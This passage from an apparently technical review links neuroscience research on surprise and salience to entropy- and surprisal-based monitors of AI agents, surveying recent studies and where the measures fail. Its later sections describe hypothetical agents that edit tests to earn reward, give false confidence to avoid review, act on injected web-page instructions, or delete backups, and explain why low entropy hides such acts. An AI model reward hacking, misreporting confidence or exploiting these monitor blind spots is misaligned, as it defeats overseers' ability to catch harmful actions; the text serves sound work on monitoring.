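Xu and colleagues explain this behaviour with the SurNoR (Surprise-Novelty-Reward) model, in which novelty acts as a kind of reward. The traps soon become familiar, so seeking out rarely seen images leads a person away from the traps and towards the goal, even before they know where it is.

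Surprise has a different role in the model, which is to control how fast it learns. The model estimates the probability p of each next image, given the current image and the chosen disc. Its surprise S is proportional to 1/p, so it rises and falls with Shannon surprise. The model converts S into a number between 0 and 1,

g = mS / (1 + mS)

where m is a constant fitted to people's behaviour. It then multiplies its old counts of where that disc led by 1 − g and adds the new observation. After an expected result, g is small and the old counts survive almost intact. After a very surprising one, the model discards most of them and nearly starts again.

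Surprise also speeds up changes to the model's habits, which are its learned values for each choice. When Xu and colleagues fitted SurNoR to the participants' choices, the learning rate for habits was 0.06 after unsurprising events and more than eight times as high after very surprising ones. Habits explained most of the choices. Participants seemed to use their knowledge of the connections between images mainly to notice changes, and much less to plan a route.

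SurNoR explained the choices better than 12 alternatives. During the first search, it predicted 51% of clicks, compared with 25% by chance and 46% for the best model based on seeking uncertain results instead of novel images. Removing the effect of surprise on learning made its predictions of choices after the swap worse.

This is good evidence that novelty and surprise affect people differently in this task. But the task was small, and it favoured novelty-seeking because the goal lay among the images people had seen least. Xu and colleagues suggest that people trying to draw an accurate map of the images might do better by seeking uncertainty, and they don't claim that novelty always drives exploration.

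The researchers also used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity at the scalp in ten participants, and analysed more than 2,500 trials. Surprise correlated with a larger positive signal about 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. The correlation with novelty began earlier, at about 200 milliseconds, and a negative correlation followed between about 450 and 550 milliseconds. A further analysis separated the overlapping effects and found that novelty and surprise each explained part of the signal at around 300 milliseconds, but novelty's earlier and later effects were no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the brain responds separately to novelty and surprise is therefore stronger than the evidence about the timing of those responses.

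Barto and colleagues' standards would make the novelty score in this study a measure of improbability. Xu and colleagues accept that it measures how rare an image is, rather than whether the image is in memory. They still distinguish it from surprise because it doesn't depend on how the participant reached the image, and because it changes slowly. After the swap, a transition that participants had expected became surprising at once, but a familiar image would take a long time to become novel again.

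### Surprise and belief updating in the brain

Surprising events usually change people's beliefs, so an experiment has to break that link to study surprise and belief change separately. *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate cortex* (O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 17 people looked as quickly as possible at dots that appeared around a circle. The dots stayed in roughly the same area for 10 to 20 trials, then moved to a new area and changed colour, which was a sign to expect more dots there. On a quarter of trials the dot was grey and could appear anywhere, and participants knew that they couldn't use grey dots to predict later ones. Both kinds of dot could appear in a surprising place, but only a new colour gave participants a reason to change their expectations.

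O'Reilly and colleagues measured surprise as Shannon surprise. Kolling, Behrens and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, give their measure of updating as

U = Σ p(a | before) [log p(a | before) − log p(a | after)]

where a is a possible location for a dot, and "before" and "after" refer to the participant's beliefs. This is closely related to Bayesian surprise, but it compares predictions about dots instead of hypotheses, and it weights the changes by the old beliefs instead of the new ones.

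Participants took longer to look at unexpected dots of both kinds, but they kept looking for longer at the ones that changed their expectations. In brain scans, surprise was associated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps control eye movements. Updating expectations was associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Of the two areas, only the parietal cortex showed activity that predicted how long participants took to look at the dot.

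Surprise and updating also had opposite effects on the pupils, which widened with surprise and, slightly later, became relatively smaller with updating. O'Reilly and colleagues found the same effects in another 18 people who judged striped patterns without moving their eyes, so neither eye movements nor the colours of the dots could explain them.

Participants couldn't tell from a dot's position alone whether to change their expectations, so they relied on its colour, whose meaning the experimenters had explained. The experiment shows that the brain can respond differently to equally unexpected events when it has information about what they mean. It doesn't explain how people decide whether an event is relevant when nobody has told them.

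Researchers also disagree about what the cingulate signal represents. Some think it reflects task difficulty, because surprising events are harder to respond to. Kolling and colleagues reply that cingulate activity in the dot experiment followed updating, even though both kinds of unexpected dot slowed people down. They also describe experiments in which it followed the value of exploring alternatives after accounting for difficulty. But *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that another study linked the same area to surprise and found no brain area that responded only to updating.

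Some of the disagreement is about words. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* uses "Bayesian surprise" for what O'Reilly and colleagues call updating. Earlier EEG studies linked Bayesian surprise to the P3a, a signal strongest towards the front of the head, and Shannon surprise to the P3b, which is strongest further back. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* found that a single measure of surprise correlated with activity during both signals. The formulas for Bayesian and Shannon surprise are different, but researchers haven't shown that each has its own signal in the brain.

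### Two senses of salience

An event can be salient because it is physically conspicuous, like a flash or a loud noise, or because it is relevant to the observer's goals. According to Zarcone and colleagues, vision researchers normally use "salience" to mean conspicuousness, while linguists also use it for things that matter in a conversation.

Expected events can be salient in either sense. A fire-alarm test held at the same time every week is impossible to ignore, but it surprises nobody and changes no beliefs. A passenger pays attention when their bus arrives on time, even though it looks and sounds like the others.

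Surprising events can also be irrelevant. A tutorial by JeVois, the maker of a small programmable camera, used Itti and Baldi's measure of surprise to find events in an hour of mostly uneventful video. The program found the passing boats, but it also flagged a bird that flew quickly across the picture. The program correctly detected the bird as surprising, but the bird may not have mattered to anyone using the camera for surveillance.

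People engaged in a task can miss surprising events. In an experiment that Zarcone and colleagues describe, people counting passes in a basketball video failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walking through the game. Missing the costumed person helped them concentrate on counting, but it would have been a serious failure if their job had been to watch for intruders.

Shannon surprise also does not depend on whether an event is good or bad. In *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals*, Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff (2020) scanned 29 people as they played a card game. Two cards were drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 10, and players bet one Swiss franc on whether the second would be higher or lower than the first. If the first card is a 2, the only lower card is the ace, which has a 1/9 chance of being drawn. Drawing it has a surprisal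 of 3.2 bits whether it wins or loses the bet. After accounting for expected reward, surprise was associated with activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learning from reward.

The anterior insula and anterior cingulate are the main parts of the *salience network*. *Dissociable Intrinsic Connectivity Networks for Salience Processing and Executive Control* (Seeley et al., 2007) identified this network by looking for brain areas whose activity rose and fell together while people lay at rest in a scanner. The paper distinguished it from a network that supports deliberate control of attention and behaviour. People who felt more anxious before the scan had stronger connections involving the cingulate part of the salience network, but anxiety was not related to the strength of connections in the control network.

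Uddin's later reviews suggest that the anterior insula detects important events and helps the brain switch from inward thought to tasks in the outside world. But activity in the network does not show why an event is salient. Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff link these areas to broken expectations, while Kolling and colleagues link the anterior cingulate to updating and to the value of exploring. So the label "salience" may cover several processes that occur in the same brain areas.

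### Dopamine responses to conspicuous and valuable events

Research on dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others, suggests that the brain may react to an event before working out its value. In the mid-1990s, researchers noticed that brief bursts of activity in dopamine cells closely matched the *reward prediction error* from reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

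Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward the animal expected beforehand, V(s′) is what it expects now, and γ discounts later rewards. The error is zero for a fully expected reward and positive for an unexpected one.

But sudden lights and sounds also produce these bursts, even when they have never come with a reward. Schultz's 2016 review, *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling: a two-component response*, proposes that the first part of the burst is a fast reaction to almost any sufficiently strong event, before the animal has identified it. The second part, in this account, reflects whether the event is better or worse than expected.

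In their 2010 review *Dopamine in Motivational Control*, Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka argue that dopamine cells also differ in type. Some follow value, becoming more active after an unexpected reward, such as juice, and less active after something unpleasant, such as a puff of air to the face. Others become more active after both, so they seem to follow how important an event is. Both types can also produce a fast alerting response to unexpected sights and sounds. Schultz attributes many of the responses to unpleasant events to how physically intense those events are, so it remains disputed how many dopamine cells follow importance.

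Researchers have often called the early responses to lights and sounds "novelty" responses, and some have suggested that they encourage animals to explore. Barto and colleagues argue that surprise is a better explanation, because the responses often continue after many presentations of the same light or sound. Animals also learn to press a bar that turns a light off about as readily as one that turns it on. Turning a light off is a sudden change but presents no new object. This second argument is indirect because it assumes that dopamine drives this kind of learning.

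In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience* (2003), Kapur proposed that psychosis arises when dopamine is released at the wrong times, making ordinary events and thoughts seem important. A patient might feel that a stranger's glance is meaningful and come to believe in a conspiracy that would explain it. Antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine receptors, would reduce the feeling of importance without directly removing the belief, so delusions might take longer to fade. This hypothesis connects the drugs' effects with what patients report, but it doesn't prove that faulty salience causes delusions. If it is right, the signalling system can produce a sense of importance when nothing important has happened.

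### What carries over to AI agents

The formulas apply to any system that assigns probabilities or keeps counts, including a program that computes the surprisal of what an agent's tools return. None of them includes the value of an outcome, so relevance to goals has to be a separate input. Suppose an agent deletes old backups every Friday. The deletion is familiar and expected, and it doesn't change beliefs about what the agent does. If this week's deletion would destroy the last working copy because the others have failed, all three scores can stay low even though the stakes are now very high. A monitor would need to know about the failed copies and why they matter.

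Bayesian surprise can reflect relevance if someone chooses hypotheses that concern the stakes, such as whether a server is a test copy or serves real customers. A message showing that it serves customers would have a high Bayesian surprise. But once the monitor is certain of this, a later command to wipe the server may have no Bayesian surprise, because it gives no new information about the kind of server. Bayesian surprise is also difficult to measure in practice, because a language model computes probabilities for tokens, and somebody still has to choose the hypotheses and find a way to estimate the model's beliefs about them.

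The experiments provide no evidence about language models. A person's pupils may widen at an unexpected dot, but that doesn't tell us whether a model's surprisal rises before a harmful command. The brain can treat surprise and updating differently, but a language model may not do so internally. Even if a model's surprisal closely matched a human brain signal, we still wouldn't know whether either one identifies the actions that could do serious harm.

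## The agent's uncertainty about its own next action

Token entropy, action entropy, semantic entropy and stated confidence are four common ways to measure how unsure an agent is about what to do next. They can give very different scores for the same action.

### Token entropy

Token entropy describes one token at a time, but a monitor needs a score for a whole action. The simplest solution is to take an average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, call this *step entropy*:

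H̄ = (1/|R|) Σ H(x)

Here R is everything the agent writes in one step, |R| is its length in tokens, and H(x) is the entropy at token x. For the web-browsing agents, R includes the reasoning before the tool call.

Averaging token entropy over a command can hide one important choice. Suppose an agent writes a 40-token command and is uncertain only about whether to run it on `staging`, a test server, or `production`, the server that customers use. If both are equally likely, that token has an entropy of 1 bit and the others have almost none, so the average is about 0.025 bits. A four-token command to open one of two equally useful files would average about 0.25 bits, ten times as much. Using the highest token entropy instead would give both commands 1 bit, which doesn't distinguish them.

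Entropy also normally peaks when an agent chooses any action. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for places to hide a watermark, a pattern that lets a dataset's owner detect that someone has trained a model on it. They found that token entropy jumped at the start of each action and then declined, because the first few tokens largely settle what the agent will do. A monitor that reacted to every jump would flag trivial actions along with important ones. To avoid this, it would need to compare the entropy at each position in an action with the usual level there.

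### Action entropy

Action entropy treats the whole action as the unit. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Nobody can list every action a language model might write, so Shen and colleagues estimate the entropy from N sampled actions:

H(s) ≈ −(1/N) Σ (1/|Yᵢ|) log π(Yᵢ | s)

Here Yᵢ is the i-th sampled action and |Yᵢ| is its length in tokens. Without the division by length, long actions would score highly just for being long. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 10-token action would have a surprisal of 1.5 bits and a 100-token action would have 15.2 bits.

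After this division, the result is an average surprisal per token rather than the entropy of a distribution over actions. If all the samples had the same length, its expected value would equal the expected step entropy. It therefore has the same weakness as step entropy. A long command with one dangerous choice in it scores low, and a harmless comment that the agent could word in many ways scores high.

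Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the measured entropy also depends on whether sampling starts before or after that reasoning. Suppose an agent is equally likely to conclude that it should delete a database or keep it, and its command almost always matches its conclusion. Sampling from before the reasoning gives 1 bit of entropy over the two commands, while sampling after it gives almost none. A monitor that used only the second measurement would rate the agent as confident, even though a second attempt would be equally likely to do the opposite.

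### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy counts different wordings of the same thing as one outcome. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, credit the idea to Kuhn and others, who applied it to single answers in 2023. The method samples several outputs, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c. For example, `ls -la`, `ls -al` and `ls -l -a` all list the same files in the same way. If an agent writes them four, three and three times in ten samples, the entropy over the exact text is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero.

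Grouping works well for short factual answers, whose wording usually shows whether they agree, but it is much harder for commands. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one order from a database, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes them all. `rm -rf build/*` empties one folder, but with a space before the slash it tries to delete everything on the computer. A program that groups commands by how similar their text looks could easily put each of these pairs together. The same command can also be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another, so the text alone may not show the difference.

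He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, returned coding agents to the same point in a run eight times and counted how often each combination of tool and object came up. This grouping suits their task, finding the files relevant to a reported bug, because the agents mostly had to search and read. It would suit an agent with write access to a database less well. If five samples back up a table and five delete it, all ten may use the same tool on the same object. The entropy would then be zero, whereas grouping the actions by effect would give 1 bit.

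Grouping actions correctly therefore requires information about what each one would do. A monitor that had this information could check directly whether any sampled action was dangerous, and would need entropy only to measure how uncertain the agent was about what to do next.

### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the agent to rate its own confidence as a number. Lin and colleagues tested this with an agent running Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The agent searched documents to answer 300 questions and got 65.7% of them right. At each step, it reported how confident it was in its current action and how likely it thought its final answer was to be correct.

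Lin and colleagues compared the agent's stated confidence that it would eventually succeed with a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 for separating successful runs from failed ones, and the step count had 0.56. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 12.5 percentage points for stated confidence and 4.6 for the step count. Neither difference was statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The product of the agent's confidence in each action so far had an AUROC of 0.63, and its advantage over the step count in ranking remained statistically reliable after the correction.

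The agent's estimates drifted steadily from about 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high by the sixth, which the average gap does not show. A monitor that called for help when confidence fell below a fixed level would therefore have been most lenient late in a run, when the agent was most likely to fail. Only 15 runs reached the six-step limit, so the size of the late error is uncertain.

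Lin and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and found that stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step count. They limit this conclusion to the agents they tested. Still, the step count is a weak baseline, because it contains no information about what the agent is doing.

An agent's confidence in each step, even when accurate, isn't enough to calculate how likely the whole run is to succeed. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the agent is 95% confident in each one, and that confidence is accurate. If errors are independent, the agent completes the task about 36% of the time. If the errors always occur together, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two ever occur in the same run, it could fail every time.

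### What each method needs

Exact token entropy requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token. A team that runs an open-weight model itself has these, and Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) chose open models partly for this reason in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* A model service may return probabilities only for the most likely tokens. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for comparing agents, rescales the returned probabilities so that they add up to one. Rescaling can change the entropy a lot. In the earlier `git` example, the four continuations had an entropy of 1.75 bits. If the service returned only the top two, their rescaled probabilities would be 2/3 and 1/3, and the entropy would be 0.92 bits.

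Some commercial models do provide token probabilities. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) obtained them from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for *TRACER*, a method for predicting when customer-service agents will fail. Those are 2025 models, and a company may not offer the same access to its newer ones, so a team should check before it builds a monitor around entropy. TRACER leaves out its probability-based score when no probabilities are available.

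Without token probabilities, a team can sample several actions and count how often each appears, or ask the agent to state its confidence. Sampling takes several model calls per action and can miss unlikely alternatives. For example, eight samples have a 66% chance of missing an alternative that the agent would choose 5% of the time. Asking for confidence adds only a line of output. A team could also run the agent's text through a separate open model, but that would measure how predictable the text was to that model, and the agent might have been much more or less certain.

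### Evidence that uncertainty marks important choices

The best evidence in favour of action entropy comes from Shen and colleagues. They ran a search agent on 70 tasks drawn at random from seven question sets, which gave 294 states. At each state, they resampled the agent's action and measured how much the reward varied, a quantity called policy-relative criticality. The choice of action made almost no difference in over half of the states, but in about 10% the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, between 20% and 80% of the sampled choices in those states led to a correct answer.

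Action entropy was higher in the critical states (p = 0.002), with a Cliff's delta of 0.42. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random critical state has higher entropy than a random non-critical one, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.42 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71.

The agent's uncertainty about its next action is useful for training. When Shen and colleagues used entropy to choose which states to explore further, the trained agent scored 58.4 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 56.2 when they chose states at random. Training can benefit from a signal that is somewhat better than chance because it uses thousands of examples, so no single error matters much.

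An AUROC of 0.71 is much less useful for choosing actions to review. Suppose entropy separated dangerous actions from harmless ones with that same AUROC, and that it followed bell curves of equal width in both groups. Flagging 1% of harmless actions would then catch about 6% of dangerous ones. With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, a reviewer would receive about 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one dangerous action.

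Critical states also differ from dangerous ones. The reward in this experiment depended only on the answer, and the agent could do little except search, read and reply. Part of the relationship between entropy and criticality also follows from the definition of criticality, as explained earlier. The experiment shows that entropy can help find states where an agent's indecision affects its answer, but it can't show whether entropy finds states where a confident agent is about to do damage.

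Xing, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding*, found a similar pattern in an agent that answers questions about videos. At each turn, the agent chooses which frames, sounds or clips to examine. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the agent's successful runs and picked the most pivotal turn in each. In 79.2% of these runs, that turn had higher entropy than the run's average.

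In one example, the agent had to identify which company appears in a video without anyone mentioning it. Entropy was about 0.40 when the agent first scanned the recording. It rose to 0.93 on the pivotal turn, when the agent realised that the soundtrack had ruled out three of the four options and decided to look for the fourth on screen. Entropy was still 0.79 on a later turn, so a threshold would have to be quite precise to flag only the pivotal turn.

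This evidence is weaker than Shen and colleagues' because Xing and colleagues didn't change the agent's choice to see whether the result changed. Gemini also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its selection. Xing and colleagues describe the difference as significant but report no statistical test, and they don't say how often ordinary turns exceeded the average. They also used only successful runs, which excludes every case in which the agent made a mistake and never recovered.

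### Evidence on mistakes and failed tasks

A monitor could also use entropy to look for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in web agents by collecting successful and failed runs on the same questions. They used a model to compare the runs and mark the wrong steps in the failed ones, and they counted every step in a successful run as correct. For Qwen3-8B, step entropy had an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting wrong final answers, but only 0.62 for detecting wrong intermediate steps. The researchers explain that an agent considers many options while exploring, so its entropy can be high even when it is doing well. This is a problem for reviewing actions, because the steps that change files or send messages usually come before the final answer.

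The entropy level that suggests an error also varied widely between models. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that converts entropy into a probability of error, then refitted it to resampled data to find a range for the entropy at which that probability reaches 50%. For steps before the final answer, the range was 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 to 1.38 for Qwen3-32B. A step with an entropy of 0.6 would be above the range for Qwen3-8B but below the range for Qwen3-32B, so a team that switches models has to reset its threshold.

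Their system used these ranges to decide when to give an agent a hint. Hints raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 32.2% to 41.5% across four sets of tasks. Accuracy reached 39.1% with hints only at the final answer and 36.6% with hints only at earlier steps, which fits the finding that entropy detects errors better at the end. But hints given at random might also have helped, so these gains don't measure how useful entropy was for timing them.

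Whether wrong runs have higher or lower entropy than correct ones can depend on the agent's *harness*, the program around a model that manages its tools, memory and instructions. Zhou and colleagues ran the same model, Gemma-4-31B, on questions containing text and images, both without tools and with three harnesses. Many of the wrong runs were long and had low entropy without tools and with OpenCode. Wrong runs had higher average entropy than correct ones with ZeroClaw, and the two groups overlapped heavily with OpenClaw. A monitor that treats high entropy as a warning could therefore do better than chance with one harness and worse than chance with another.

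Repetition may explain some of the long, confident failures. When a model keeps writing the same thing, its text becomes easier to predict, so its entropy falls as it gets stuck. Zhou and colleagues used a model to label the errors in a separate sample of 2,857 wrong attempts by several models and harnesses, and 67% of the attempts were labeled as having repetitive cycles. They didn't test whether those cycles caused the low entropy. They also found that entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether or not the run ended correctly.

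The relationship between entropy and success also depends on the type of model and the difficulty of the task. Zhao and colleagues studied groups of small models that solve problems together. Qwen models had higher total entropy than Llama models and were more accurate, but within each family higher entropy went with lower accuracy. Low entropy in the first round of discussion predicted success on easy maths problems, while higher average entropy during reasoning predicted success on problems of medium difficulty, perhaps because the models needed to explore several approaches.

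Entropy may therefore reflect the task more than the particular step. When He and colleagues replayed coding agents from 190 points in 38 runs, they found that the variation in results depended mainly on the task. At some points the agent always took the same next action, while at others it varied. Even so, the effect of individual steps on the results was too small to locate with the number of replays they could run. If this holds for other agents, a reviewer who receives the highest-entropy actions will mostly see steps from a few hard tasks.

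TRACER tries to improve on plain averages by removing tokens that contain little information. Tayebati and colleagues calculate the surprisal of each step as

U = (1/|I|) Σ −log p(w)

where I contains only the tokens that pass a filter. The filter drops common words such as "the", pure numbers, and any token whose probability is above a cut-off. This prevents predictable text from diluting the score, but numbers can matter enormously. An agent that hesitates between refunding $50 and $5,000 may be uncertain only about a token that the filter removes.

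TRACER scores surprisal along with repetition, mismatches between a tool call and its result, and mismatches between the agent's messages and the user's replies. It takes the largest of these scores at each step, then combines the highest values from the whole run. Tayebati and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies. They used three models in each area and measured how well each signal predicted that the agent would fail its task.

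| Signal | Lowest AUROC | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TRACER | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Stated confidence was no better than guessing on average, and in one case it ranked successful runs as riskier than failed ones 71% of the time. Semantic entropy did slightly better than normalised entropy in all nine comparisons. TRACER beat both every time, but its advantage may come mostly from detecting repetition and mismatches. Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER with either the agent's signals or the user's removed, which doesn't isolate the effect of surprisal.

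Run length may also partly explain TRACER's results. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, agents that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, while those that reached the six-step limit succeeded 13% of the time. Any score that tends to grow with the number of steps will therefore look predictive of failure. TRACER's score includes the highest risk at any step, and longer runs have more chances to produce a high value. Tayebati and colleagues compared TRACER with four other uncertainty measures, but not with the number of steps alone.

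They also report that TRACER often gives an early warning. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it flagged 68% of failed airline tasks and 97% of failed shop and phone tasks within the first fifth of the run. They don't report how many successful runs it flagged equally early, which one would need to know to judge whether the warning would be useful.

### Failure and harm are different targets

None of these studies labelled actions as harmful or irreversible. Shen, Zhou, Zhao, Lin and their colleagues checked whether agents gave correct answers. Tayebati and colleagues checked whether agents completed tasks, and He and colleagues checked whether agents found the right files. Zhang and colleagues used a model to judge which steps were wrong, and Xing and colleagues used a model to judge which turns were pivotal.

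An agent can fail at a task without doing harm, as when it gives up on a hard question, or complete the task while doing serious harm, as when it frees up disk space by deleting the only backups. A study that labels outcomes by task success would count that deletion as part of a good run. If entropy were low before the deletion, the study would count the low score as correct.

A direct test would record an agent's entropy before each action, use people or simulations to label the action's effects, and compare the entropy of harmful and harmless actions. The comparison should match actions by task, type and position in the run. Otherwise, entropy might appear to detect harm only because harmful actions were more common in hard tasks or used tools for which entropy is always higher.

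### Confident mistakes

All four methods measure the agent's own uncertainty, so they miss errors the agent makes confidently. The mistaken deletion in the earlier four-case example is the extreme case. Tayebati and colleagues call this *false confidence*, where surprisal stays low while an agent repeats itself or misuses a tool. Semantic entropy doesn't solve this, because ten samples can all contain the same mistake.

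The agent may also have been uncertain earlier and then relied on an assumption it never checked. For example, its entropy may be high when it guesses that a server is a test copy but low by the time it wipes the server. A monitor that scored each action separately would miss the connection, and a reviewer who saw the early guess would need to realise how much depended on it.

### How training lowers entropy

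Reinforcement learning can make an agent confident even where several actions would be reasonable. A widely used method called GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a score:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

R is the attempt's reward. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below. Once an approach starts to succeed, the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it further, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep alternatives. If an agent's preference between two actions moves from 60:40 to 99:1, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.97 to 0.08 bits.

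Shen and colleagues observed this in their search agents. Under GRPO, entropy quickly dropped and barely recovered. Under their own method, which updates the model only on actions from high-entropy states, entropy stayed higher and rose during training. Maximum-entropy training, which Huang and colleagues used for their driving policies, avoids the problem more directly by rewarding randomness.

Lower entropy can be good, because a model that has learned the right answer should be sure of it. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which reducing entropy improved accuracy, and other research in which reducing it too far made models overconfident. The result depends on what the reward measures. The coding agent in the earlier example, rewarded only for passing tests, could become sure of a fix that exposes customers' data.

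This makes thresholds unreliable over time. A team might find that entropy above a certain level usually means trouble, then install a newly trained version of the same model that rarely reaches that level. It would then get fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement in safety. Other kinds of training can also affect stated confidence. Lin and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can make a model's confidence less accurate, and that rewarding a model for how it expresses uncertainty may change the signal without fixing the errors.

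### Misconduct without doubt

An agent may also do something forbidden on purpose. Suppose a coding agent has learned that it can earn its reward by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. It may put nearly all of its probability on editing the tests, so its entropy would be low. If a monitor asked only how likely the tests were to pass, and not whether the method was acceptable, the agent could truthfully answer 99%. An agent that had learned to avoid review could also give false numbers.

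Something similar can happen when an attacker hides instructions in a web page. If the agent treats them like any other request, its uncertainty may be no higher when it sends a customer's data to a stranger than when it sends any other message.

The surprisal of the action taken can reveal some misconduct that entropy misses. If an agent edits the tests in 2% of attempts and fixes the program in the rest, its entropy is only 0.14 bits, but the choice to edit the tests has a surprisal of 5.6 bits. The monitor would have to measure the surprisal of the agent's reasoning too, since the agent may decide to edit the tests while reasoning and then write a command that is easy to predict. If the agent edits the tests in 98% of attempts, the surprisal of that choice falls to 0.03 bits, so the monitor would be least likely to flag the agents that cheat most often.

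## Unexpected observations and unusual behaviour

An agent that relies on a false tool result can have low entropy over its next action, so its entropy gives no warning of the error. A monitor can instead measure how improbable the tool result was, or how far the agent's behaviour is from a set of past runs. The results of both methods depend heavily on what is defined as normal.

### Surprisal of tool outputs

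The surprisal of a tool's result depends on what the model has read beforehand. An error message looks odd in any run, while a wrong payment method looks odd only to someone who knows the customer's account. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, therefore calculate two surprisals for each tool result x:

S₀(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | schema)

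S₁(x) = −(1/|x|) log P(x | schema, run so far)

Here |x| is the result's length in tokens, and the schema is a description of the tool and the format of its results. The run so far includes the company's policies, the customer's messages and earlier tool results. The gap G = S₁ − S₀ is normally negative, because context makes a result easier to predict. Suppose an order record has an average surprisal of S₀ = 0.9 nats per token given the schema alone and S₁ = 0.3 given the run so far, so the gap is −0.6. A false value that conflicts with the conversation might raise S₁ to 0.4 without changing S₀, which would raise the gap to −0.5.

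The researchers also measured how each result affected the agent's next decision. The agent could call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer, so it had 17 possible actions. The researchers calculated the action entropy over these without sampling, and its maximum is log 17, or 2.83 nats. This measure ignores differences in how a reply is worded, but it also ignores the details that the agent gives to a tool, so a small refund and a huge one count as the same action.

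The experiment replayed 53 online-shop tasks from τ²-bench with Qwen3-8B and changed the result of one order lookup in each. In one version, an error message replaced the order record. In another, the record showed a false order status, such as one that would allow different changes to the order. In a third, the record included a payment method that looked valid but didn't belong to the customer. Not every task allowed every change, so the number of tasks differs between versions.

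| Fault | S₀ rose | Gap rose | Most likely action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 |
| False payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 |

The last column excludes tasks in which the agent was already almost certain what to do next. Error messages always raised the surprisal given the schema. The false payment method widened the difference from normal in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct method had already appeared in the run, and in none of the other six. The false order status did little better than chance on either measure. Customers had described their orders in ordinary language, so noticing the contradiction often required reasoning about the shop's policies.

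The false status was also the most worrying fault, because it pushed the agent towards altering data. After a false status, the agent's most likely action changed 15 times over the rest of the run, nine times to a tool that alters data and never to a check. After an error message, it changed 28 times, including 16 times to looking up data again. Surprisal worked best on the error message and worst on the false status.

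Action entropy didn't reliably reveal the faults. Its median was only 0.005 nats when results were true. Two false statuses raised entropy from below 0.01 to above 0.5 nats, but the median change at later steps was close to zero for every fault.

These counts probably overstate what a working monitor could do, because Xu and colleagues compared each false result with the true one. A working monitor would have only the result it receives, and one false word may barely change the average surprisal of a long record. The researchers also used one small model and one kind of fault site, and they made the agent follow a fixed sequence of actions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a false status would have led to a wrong change. They predict that a plausible false note about the returns policy, which contradicts nothing in the run, would affect neither surprisal nor action entropy. They didn't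 test this, but an attacker would try to write this sort of text.

### How anomaly detection works

An anomaly detector applies the same idea to any behaviour that software can measure. Its developers start with a reference set of normal cases, such as past runs that caused no trouble. They choose what to measure, fit a model of how those measurements vary, and score new cases by how far they are from the model or how improbable they are under it. To set a threshold, they score normal cases left out of the fitting and pick a level that, for example, only 1% of them exceed.

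A common score is the *Mahalanobis distance* D, which is given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements for the new case and μ is the list of their averages. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together.

Suppose an agent reads an average of 20 files per session, with a standard deviation of 5, and opens an average of 4 network connections, with a standard deviation of 2. The two counts have a correlation of 0.8, because large jobs need more of both. A session with 30 files and 8 connections is two standard deviations above average on both, and its Mahalanobis distance is 2.1. A session with 10 files and 8 connections is equally far from each average, but its distance is 6.3, because small jobs rarely need so many connections.

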